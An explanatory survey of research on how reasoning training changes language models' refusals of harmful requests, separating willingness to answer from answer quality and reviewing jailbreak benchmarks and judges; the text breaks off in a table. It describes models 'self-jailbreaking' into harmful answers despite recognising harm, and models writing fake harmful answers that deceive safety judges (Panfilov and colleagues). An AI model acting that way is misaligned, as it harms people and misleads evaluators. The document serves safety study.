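# Lower refusal rates and more capable harmful answers after reasoning training

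## Harmful requests, refusals and reasoning training

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. Many developers now also train their models to reason, which means writing out their work on a problem before answering it. This reasoning training has made models far better at mathematics, programming and science questions, and it can also change how they respond to harmful requests. A model may refuse fewer of them, and its answers to those it does not refuse may be more accurate, more detailed and easier to act on. A single published score often covers both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well.

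### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a model has learned to do little more than continue text from web pages and books. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training, when it also learns to refuse harmful requests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests and replies, then adjust the model until it produces similar replies. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model also learns to refuse. Making these pairs about 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues.

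Developers can also train on preferences. They gather several responses to the same request, mark some as better than others, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the marks. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA model of that name, describes the safety part of such a dataset. For each harmful prompt, the developers marked a safe response as "chosen" and an unsafe one as "rejected". They obtained some of the unsafe responses with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They also marked needless refusals of harmless requests as "rejected", since refusing every request would be safe but would make the model useless.

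Training of this kind often gives a model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Whether it refuses then depends heavily on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training. Two questions asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one whose wording hinted slightly more at bad intent.

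In GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal training with safe-completion training. The reward depends on what the response contains, and a severely unsafe response earns no reward, however helpful it is. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving high-level guidance without the operational detail, and declining while suggesting something safer. High-level guidance is hard to classify when counting refusals, because it is neither a refusal nor quite what the user asked for.

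### What reasoning training rewards

A chat model without reasoning starts its reply straight after the user's prompt, so it has to decide whether to refuse before it writes the first token (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). A reasoning model first writes out its working in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then gives the final answer. The decision to refuse may form at any point along the way. The two main ways developers teach models to write useful chains of thought are reasoning RL and distillation.

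Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines as post-training against automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For every question, the training program samples 16 attempts from the model and scores each one. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass a set of tests. The model also gets a reward for putting its chain of thought between the right markers, but nobody grades the reasoning itself. The program then adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above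 their group's average become more likely. DeepSeek trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with this procedure alone. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its chains of thought grew steadily longer.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions cover mathematics, coding, science and logic, with between 15,000 and 26,000 questions in each group. They all have checkable answers, so a refusal is never correct. A refusal would score zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model would never score lower by attempting a question than by refusing it.

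A similar pattern appears on ordinary factual questions. In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left 81. The two models differ in more than reasoning RL, and reluctance to guess at a fact is different from reluctance to help with a fraud. Still, the gap makes it reasonable to ask whether R1's greater readiness to attempt an answer carries over to harmful requests.

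Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting point, which could protect refusals that the model learned earlier. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) base a theoretical argument on this penalty and test models that had gone through reasoning RL on mathematics or code with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

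In distillation, a developer collects chains of thought and answers from a strong reasoning model (the teacher) and fine-tunes another model (the student, usually smaller) to imitate them, without any trial and error. DeepSeek made its distilled models from about 800,000 such samples. Roughly 395,000 were mathematics and 211,000 code, and most of the rest were general material such as writing tasks and factual questions. The students had no reinforcement learning. The teacher's training included a stage that rewarded safe responses, but Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the students.

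Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller, cleaner experiment in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They took pretrained models that had received no instruction training and fine-tuned them on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by another model, Qwen3-32B. The training set included only solutions whose final answer a checker had confirmed, and it contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then tested the fine-tuned models for safety.

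So neither method needs safety data, but developers can add it. The full DeepSeek-R1 had a second round of reinforcement learning that included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. Responses to these were scored by a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used this reward model only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to consult a written safety policy in its chain of thought. Two reasoning models may therefore have completely different safety training.

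Training without safety data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned chat models on common, harmless instruction datasets and found that this weakened their refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

### The parts of a safety test

A safety test needs a set of harmful requests, a model to respond to them, a judge to rate the responses, and a way to combine the ratings into one number.

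Researchers mostly take the requests from shared collections. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 "forbidden prompts" in six categories, including illegal goods, disinformation and violence. They kept only prompts that the major developers' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. The second condition makes the answers easy to check, but it probably also limits how much better a more capable model's answers can be. HarmBench, built by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, some with an image or a background document. Testers may send the requests unchanged or disguise them with a jailbreak.

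Human judges are slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels for 1,361 responses. Their automatic judge, a language model with written criteria, could grade responses to their whole collection under each of a dozen different jailbreaks for less than a dollar in total. Most published results come from automatic judges.

Three measures recur in the results. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests the model declines to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests whose responses the judge classes as unsafe, though the requests may be plain ones with no attack involved. The harmfulness score is the judge's average rating of the responses to all the requests, including refusals, which normally get the lowest rating.

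Beyond that, practice varies a good deal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, borrows the StrongREJECT prompts but has Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, judge the responses.

| Work | Harmful requests | Judge | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330, in 11 categories of prohibited use | GPT-4 | Average score from 1 to 5; share of responses scoring 5 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 510 behaviours | Classifiers | ASR |
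| Souly and colleagues | 313 forbidden prompts | Language model with a rubric, or a small fine-tuned model | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | 1,418, from five collections | A score predictor and the HarmBench classifier | Score from 0 to 4; share of responses classed as harmful |
| Ren and colleagues | The HEx-PHI collection | GPT-4.1 | Harmfulness score; ASR |

A harmfulness score of 2 is close to the safe end of one scale and halfway up another. The same name can also refer to different quantities. Ren and colleagues define the ASR as the share of responses that the judge gives the top score of 5, a measure that Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate.

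Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of a response could alone move the ASR by up to 30% under some older judging methods, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. A reasoning model could easily still be writing its chain of thought when it reaches that limit; Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768. Papers also differ in what the judge reads. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave theirs only the final answer, whereas *SAVeR$^2$* adds a separate benchmark for the chain of thought. On these points, comparisons between models are usually sound within a paper but often not across papers.

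### One score, two explanations

Suppose a research group tests a chat model on 100 harmful requests. A judge scores the harmfulness of each response from 0 (useless to someone with bad intentions) to 1 (as useful to them as a response could be), and the average score is 0.1. After the model goes through reasoning training, the group repeats the test with the same requests and judge, and the average score doubles to 0.2.

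Suppose the original model refused 80 of 100 requests, and its 20 answers were on average half as useful as they could have been. After reasoning training, it might answer 40 requests, with answers no more useful than before. Or it might still refuse the same 80 requests but give fully useful answers to the other 20. Either change would give an average score of 0.2, as would a mixture, such as 30 answers that are two-thirds as useful as possible.

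A rise in the average score from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't show whether the model refused less often, gave more capable harmful answers, or both. The average covers all 100 responses and counts each refusal as zero, so it doesn't show how many zeros there were. A more careful judge would not help, because this one made no mistakes.

Reporting two quantities instead of one would help. The compliance rate (p) is the share of harmful requests that the model attempts to answer, or one minus the refusal rate. Answer quality (q) is the average usefulness, from 0 to 1, of the harmful answers it gives. If the invented model has become more willing to answer, p has risen from 20% to 40% and q is still 0.5, whereas if its answers have improved, p is still 20% and q has risen from 0.5 to 1.

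Souly and colleagues already make this distinction. They observe that a model gives useful information on a forbidden prompt only when it is both willing and capable, and their scoring rule has a part for each. p is easier to interpret than q because it measures willingness more or less directly. q is an incomplete measure of ability because it covers only the requests that the model answered, and it is unknown what the model would have written for the other 80.

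## Willingness to answer harmful requests

Willingness is how readily a model attempts a harmful request instead of refusing it. The compliance rate (p) measures this by whether the model attempts each request, regardless of its chain of thought or the quality of its answer.

A model's willingness to answer harmful requests differs from recognition, which is whether it can tell that a request is harmful. Researchers usually test recognition by showing the model a request and asking whether it is safe, but a model may correctly call a request unsafe and then answer it anyway. Willingness also differs from ability, because a model may attempt a request and produce something wrong or too vague to use. Such an answer does little harm, but it is not a refusal, and a more capable model with the same willingness would have done more harm.

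### What counts as an attempt

Many responses are neither a plain refusal nor a plain answer. A workable rule is to read only the final answer, ignore its tone, and count the request as attempted if the model tries to provide any of the harmful content the user requested.

Under this rule, a warning followed by the harmful content counts as an attempt. In one example from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), a user asked a reasoning model for help with a website glorifying hate crimes. The model first called the idea illegal and unethical, then offered a step-by-step guide on the grounds that it could be educational. A program that looks for phrases of disapproval would record this answer as a refusal. Yong and Bach instructed their judge, a language model, to ignore tone and rate the content.

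Partial refusals are harder to classify, because researchers disagree about how to count them. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, count a response as a success for the attacker only if it complies fully. Yong and Bach count it as harmful if it contains a single non-trivial detail about how to carry out the request. A response that withholds most of what the user wanted but gives one such detail is therefore safe in the first test and harmful in the second. Under the rule above, it is an attempt. Counting partial refusals as a separate group would be better still. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests outright, partly refuses 10 and answers 30, readers can then see that p is 30% on a strict count and 40% on a loose one.

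A safe redirection, such as declining to help with a fraud and explaining how to report one, is a refusal. The high-level guidance that OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give is harder to classify. If the guidance would not help anyone carry out the harmful request, the model has refused the harmful part, however friendly the answer sounds. A judge may disagree, because general but vague guidance scores just high enough to count as harmful under Yong and Bach's criteria.

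A model sometimes argues for answering in its chain of thought and then refuses. This counts as a refusal in the compliance rate because the user receives a refusal. Yong and Bach found that about 37% of the safe responses from one of their models followed a chain of thought that had argued for answering. Such an argument is not harmful content in itself, but a chain of thought can also contain harmful content, and users of many open models can read it. The chain of thought should therefore be scored separately for harmful content.

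Tests most often misclassify failed attempts. A model that tries to help with a harmful request but writes something useless was willing, yet most judges will class its response as not harmful, along with the refusals. The lowest score in Yong and Bach's criteria covers both. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) define the refusal rate as one minus the attack success rate, and acknowledge that they leave aside fake refusals and ambiguous answers. This shortcut is fair for a capable model, which rarely fails at an easy request, but it can make a weak model look cautious when it is only incompetent.

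Cho and colleagues gave 1,000 requests from one collection to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, before and after a form of reasoning RL. A classifier labeled 62.6% of the responses harmful before the training and 38.0% after it. A second judge, which rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave averages of 2.90 before and 2.76 after. The average should have fallen much further if the model had started refusing a quarter of the requests, so many of the responses that stopped counting as harmful were probably poor or incomplete attempts rather than refusals.

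Refusals can also lower a model's accuracy score. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from, and counted refusals separately from accuracy. On short, harmless ethics questions with an ordinary prompt, average accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7% in models fine-tuned on written reasoning. Their refusal rate on the same questions rose from 0.5% to 82.7%, so they had mostly stopped answering, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that their moral judgement had become much worse. (The fine-tuned models' accuracy and refusal rates add up to more than 100%, so either some responses count as both correct and refused, or the accuracy figure excludes some refusals.) Neither a low harmfulness rate nor low accuracy shows how often a model refused, so refusals have to be counted separately.

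### Nine models before and after reasoning training

Yong and Bach provide the most direct evidence that reasoning training can make models more willing to answer harmful requests. They compared each of nine reasoning models with a chat model from before the reasoning training. The reasoning models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and range in size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. None of the added training was meant to change how the models treat harmful requests.

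| Reasoning model | Parameters (billions) | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three models) | 7, 14 and 32 | Fine-tuning on about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems |
| R1-distilled Qwen and R1-distilled Llama | 7 and 8 | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | 0.6 | Microsoft's code reasoning data |
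| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen | 1.5 | Reinforcement learning on top of a distilled model |
| UniReason-Qwen3-RL | 14 | Reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems |

The researchers sent each model the 313 forbidden prompts from Souly and colleagues, undisguised, and limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the answer did not help with the request, a 3 that it gave an accurate outline with gaps, and a 5 that it could hardly be improved. Every answer scoring above 1 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

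The chat models had ASRs below 5%, and the reasoning models had ASRs between 60% and 95%. On 313 requests, that is an increase from at most 15 harmful answers to at least 187.

The nine comparisons don't all isolate the effect of reasoning training equally well. Yong and Bach trace the distilled Qwen models to Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model with refusal training, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report that DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics model that already gave harmful responses to most requests in the tests by Cho and colleagues. Some of the gap for that pair may therefore come from the choice of comparison model. The s1.1 models don't have this problem because their developers started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. The ASR of s1.1-7B was 80.2% after training on only about a thousand problems.

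Yong and Bach read the chains of thought to find out how the models came to answer. They often found what they call self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way into fulfilling a request that it has identified as harmful, without any persuasion from the user. The model might assume that the user has a harmless purpose, treat the question as hypothetical, or name some good that could come of answering. The thousand training problems for s1.1 contain none of the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, so the model did not copy the behaviour from them. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences and checked its results against 250 chains of thought that they had labelled by hand. Of the chains that GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the chains that contained it.

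Self-jailbreaking accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The other harmful answers came without any such argument, so self-jailbreaking can't be the whole explanation, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

The models could still recognise harm, so a loss of that ability does not explain why they answered harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach also asked three of the reasoning models whether each of the 313 requests was safe, and the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of them. This second test is limited because all 313 requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

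### A measure of compliance inside the model

Yong and Bach then looked for the change in s1.1-7B's activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. Researchers can often find a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour. To find one for compliance, Yong and Bach put 100 safety-related questions to the original Qwen model, once with standing instructions to help with everything and once with instructions to decline. They kept the responses that followed the instructions and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness the same way, with instructions to call requests safe or unsafe.

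The compliance score at layer l is ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖, where h is the model's activation at that layer, v is the compliance direction there, and V is the compliance directions of all layers joined into one vector. A higher score means the activation points more towards compliance.

Yong and Bach measured the score at the last token of each harmful prompt. It was much higher in s1.1-7B than in the original Qwen model, and the gap appeared in the later layers. Part of the change in willingness was therefore present before the model began its chain of thought.

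The chain of thought added to this willingness. For 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking, Yong and Bach measured the compliance and perceived harmfulness scores before and after the self-jailbreaking sentence. They then made the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an argument for answering, and measured again. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed them by only −0.2 and 0.1. The preceding text was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the sentence itself. When Yong and Bach pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

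The measurement of whether the models initially perceived a harmful request as harmful is shaky, because the result depended on how Yong and Bach calculated the direction. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt gave strongly positive scores, while averaging over the tokens of the response gave negative ones. The drop after a self-jailbreaking sentence appeared with both methods.

### Repair with 50 safety examples

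Yong and Bach next retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding just 50 examples from STAR-1 to its training data. STAR-1 is a collection of 1,000 harmful requests, each with reasoning that recalls a usage policy, explains how the request breaks it, and ends in a refusal. The ASR on the 313 requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. The same method lowered a Llama model's ASR from 81.7% to 8.1%.

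The retraining was less effective against disguised requests. On a large collection of jailbreak prompts, the retrained Qwen model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.7%, still far below the 90.7% for s1.1-7B. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples did not help much more, probably because none of them contains a disguised request.

The retrained model generated arguments for answering before about 37% of its safe responses, but refused anyway. Its compliance score had also dropped, so the safety examples made self-jailbreaking much less likely to succeed, though they did not stop it.

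The repair also helps to show that ASR rose after reasoning training mainly because the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, and fell after retraining mainly because it became less willing. The retrained model was as good at mathematics and science as s1.1-7B, but its ASR was about as low as those of the chat models, so a lack of ability can't explain its low ASR. In principle, the chat models could have had low ASRs because they tried to answer and failed, but they are competent assistants, so a lack of ability can't easily explain their low ASRs either.

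The study provides much less evidence about answer quality. The ASR counts a vague answer scoring 2 the same as an expert one scoring 5. About 90% of the answers in the 102 self-jailbreaking cases scored 3, but Yong and Bach had picked those cases for their chains of thought, and there is no comparison group. The chat models gave at most 15 harmful answers each, which is too few to estimate q with any confidence. Reasoning training may have improved the answers, made them worse or left their quality unchanged.

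### When the decision to refuse forms

The compliance score suggests that the outcome is partly settled before the model starts reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much also depends on the chain of thought. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five final answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more closely than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning does affect whether the model refuses.

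The researchers then selected prompts for which the chain of thought clearly determined whether the model complied, cut each chain off after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was usually fixed within the first few sentences, and often by the first. Two opening sentences meant almost the same thing, yet 15 continuations of one had an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while all 15 continuations of the other scored 0. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned the association from DeepSeek-R1.

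A distilled model, then, doesn't necessarily work through a harmful request the way it works through an equation. On these prompts, it starts in one of two familiar ways and continues from there. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to consult a safety policy in its chain of thought, decided more gradually and refused more often overall. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because the outcomes varied so much, and they may vary less for most harmful requests.

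Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Models that did well had little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%.

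Yin and colleagues interpret the high predictions during the reasoning as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers from general conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal. The plateau might then show that the model still recognizes the harm, and the cliff that it is about to answer anyway, even if it never intended to refuse.

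After reasoning training, models can still recognize harmful requests that they no longer refuse. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes included a safety concern about a disguised request before the model did what the user had asked.

The likely reason is that models represent compliance and perceived harmfulness separately. Yong and Bach build on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models. In the Qwen model, the directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones 0). Yong and Bach also asked a model to classify whether a harmful request could cause harm. The model declined the task when they pushed its activations away from compliance,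 but did the task and called the request safe when they pushed them away from perceived harmfulness.

Training on mathematics gives a model a lot of practice at working on whatever task it is given until it has an answer, but no reason to forget that fraud is illegal. If recognising harm and refusing are separate, that practice can weaken refusals without affecting recognition. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has shown that it is what happens during training.

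A model that can still recognise harmful requests is also easier to repair, because it only has to relearn how to respond to them. If it had lost that ability, it would have to relearn what is harmful across every kind of request, and 50 examples would hardly be enough.

### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

Most of the models in Yong and Bach's study learned at least partly by imitating written reasoning. In November 2025, Cho and colleagues compared this kind of supervised fine-tuning with reasoning RL and found very different results. They gave the same 1,418 harmful requests to eight models from the Qwen2.5 family, six trained with reasoning RL and two with supervised fine-tuning, and compared each model with its version before that training.

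After reasoning RL, the average harmfulness score fell by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of responses classed as harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.828 and the share by almost 25 percentage points. Cho and colleagues conclude that reasoning RL keeps safety intact.

Their results for individual models vary more than the averages. The table shows the share of harmful responses across all five request collections, calculated from the figures they report for each collection.

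| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
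| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, first algorithm | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, second algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The share of harmful responses rose slightly in four of the six models after reasoning RL. The average fell only because of the other two, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already refused few requests. The two judges disagreed about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the fall in those two models may have had little to do with refusals.

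The top three rows are the fairest comparison, because all three models started from the same chat model. Reasoning RL added 4 points, and the two kinds of fine-tuning added 15 and 34. Fine-tuning therefore did far more damage, as Cho and colleagues say, but for a model that starts out refusing most harmful requests, the effect of reasoning RL is better described as "a small increase" than "no change". With only one model trained by RL and two by fine-tuning, it is hard to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. The two fine-tuned models differ from each other by 19 points, which is more than the 11 points between the RL model and the closer of the two.

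Cho and colleagues support their result with a theoretical argument. In it, a model answers a prompt by following one of many possible paths r, each with a chance g(r) of earning the reward. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of each path by a factor proportional to exp(g(r)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so paths with a higher chance of reward become more common. If a path's safety is unrelated to its chance of reward, training favors safe and unsafe paths equally and average safety doesn't change.

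The argument depends on that condition, which Cho and colleagues point out holds if the reward is zero outside the intended task, as a mathematics reward would be for a request about fraud. But the formula assumes the model can adjust to each prompt independently. A real model uses the same parameters for mathematics problems and requests about fraud, so training on one can change its behaviour on the other. If the condition fails, the penalty offers little protection. In Cho and colleagues' training runs, β was 0.001 or less, which allows a rewarded path to become more likely by a factor of up to e^1,000.

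Other results for reasoning RL are less reassuring. UniReason, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, was one of the nine reasoning models with an ASR of at least 60% in Yong and Bach's test. Kini and colleagues measured toxic language, which is a different problem from answering harmful requests, though safety training is meant to suppress both. With an ordinary prompt, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for chat models, 31.4% after reasoning RL and 41.9% after fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues' results follow the same order, but here reasoning RL had a clear effect. For harmful requests, Kini and colleagues report that the share of safe responses was 80% for chat models and 20% for distilled ones.

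Willingness could also have changed even though scores changed little after reasoning RL, because p and q could have moved in opposite directions. If a model went from attempting 40% of requests with an average answer quality of 0.5 to attempting 32% with a quality of 0.625, it would be more cautious and more capable, but its average score would still be 0.2. A model could also become less cautious and less capable without its score changing. Mathematics training makes some offsetting change plausible, and detecting it would require counting refusals.

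### DeepSeek-R1 and other pairs of models

Researchers have also compared finished reasoning models with chat models from the same family. These comparisons are weaker evidence about cause because the two models usually differ in more than their reasoning training. However, they cover larger models that many people use.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on 200 requests from HarmBench. Llama-Guard flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0% of V3's. The rates for the two smaller chat models in the test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were 13.5% and 0.5%. Half of the 24-response gap between R1 and V3 comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the classifier flagged 13 of R1's 28 responses (46.4%) and 1 of V3's (3.6%). On misinformation and cybercrime, V3 already gave many harmful responses and R1 gave only a few more.

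The chemical and biological result may reflect a sharp drop in refusals in that one area. Alternatively, V3 might have answered some of these requests, but with too little detail to be flagged. The comparison doesn't include a count of refusals, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model also did worse than others on HarmBench in DeepSeek's own tests, but attributes this to questions about intellectual property, a subject that none of the six categories in *Thoughtology* covers. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service add a separate system for controlling risk.

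The gap disappears with later versions of the same two models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives success rates of 30.8% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 30.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on 120 new harmful prompts written in the style of HarmBench. On 96 jailbreak prompts the chat model did much worse, with a success rate of 66.7% against 39.6% for R1. The report also tests DeepSeek-V3.1, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. Its success rate on the plain requests was 28.3% without reasoning and 26.7% with it, a difference of two prompts. Because this comparison uses the same trained model in both cases, it isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning but can't show the effect of the training.

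Krishna and colleagues ran 35 kinds of attack on three pairs of models and found the reasoning models slightly less vulnerable, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 42.5%, against 45.5% for the non-reasoning models. R1 did somewhat better than V3, and NVIDIA's reasoning version of Llama did better than the original, while the two Qwen models were almost level.

The averages combine large differences in both directions. The reasoning models wrote malicious software less often when asked (65.5% against 84.4%), but an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against them about twice as often (63.0% against 30.8%). Nearly half of the 35 attacks were versions of one role-playing prompt, so a different selection could easily have reversed the overall result. Some of the tests check whether a model will output certain computer code, which is only loosely related to willingness to help with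 a harmful request. The pairs are also not closely matched, since the Llama reasoning model has 49 billion parameters and its partner has 70 billion, and the Qwen chat model is specialized for programming.

Whether reasoning training raises or lowers willingness to answer harmful requests therefore depends on the training and on the test. Fine-tuning a chat model on written reasoning without any safety examples raises it most consistently, and often by a large amount. Reasoning RL had a much smaller effect in the closest comparison, though not in every model. For a finished product such as R1, safety training can outweigh either effect, and the result may depend on the version and the choice of requests. Almost all of these results measure the share of harmful responses, not the number of refusals, so they are most reliable as evidence about willingness where the change is large and the models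 could already answer the requests.

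## Ability to give useful harmful answers

A model's ability is how useful its answer to a harmful request would be for the harmful purpose if it tried to answer. The test is what the answer would let a person do, such as complete a fraud or break into a computer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al.) defines the harmfulness of an unsafe response in nearly the same way, as the degree of help it gives to a malicious request.

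### The parts of answer quality

To be useful, an answer has to be correct, with true claims and steps that work. It has to be specific, naming the particular tool or amount needed rather than just the kind. It has to be complete enough that the reader can fill any gaps. And it has to be actionable, so that a person with realistic skills and equipment could carry it out in the order given.

These properties can't simply be added up, because one wrong step can make nine right ones worthless. A missing step matters much less to an expert than to a beginner, so answer quality (q) depends partly on the reader, which a single number from 0 to 1 can't show.

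An answer can be long, neatly structured and confident in tone but still be wrong, so these traits are not on the list. Useful answers often have them, since full instructions take more words than a hint.

Suppose someone asks two models how to get a stolen payment card past a shop's fraud checks. One model writes a confident 1,500-word answer with headings and numbered steps, but the whole plan relies on a loophole that never existed. The quality of that answer is close to zero because nobody could use it. The other model correctly identifies a real weakness in two sentences, which could be valuable to an experienced fraudster but less so to a beginner who doesn't know the rest of the procedure.

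A judge could easily rank these two answers in the wrong order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT judge. The judge records whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the response was, choosing the higher score when in doubt. It is supposed to mention errors in its explanation but does not score correctness, so the long answer could get full marks.

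Models do write answers that look harmful but would not work, sometimes on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) tested more than 80 models on harmful requests, which they could refuse, answer, or pretend to answer with a harmless fake. Many chose the fake. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, listed chemicals and described how to make them, including two that do not exist.

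Panfilov and colleagues then instructed every model to write fakes, removed the refusals, and scored the rest with eight common judges. All eight, including StrongREJECT running on GPT-5-mini, a capable model, classed fakes as harmful answers. The scores also rose with the general capability of the model that wrote the fakes. A higher harmfulness rating for a more capable model may therefore mean only that its wrong answers are more convincing.

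### Two pairs of models

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how useful the harmful answers of reasoning and chat models are. They compared Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, with R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Llama 3.3. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and added OpenAI's o3-mini to see how a reasoning model with much stronger safeguards would do.

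| Test | Figure shown | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
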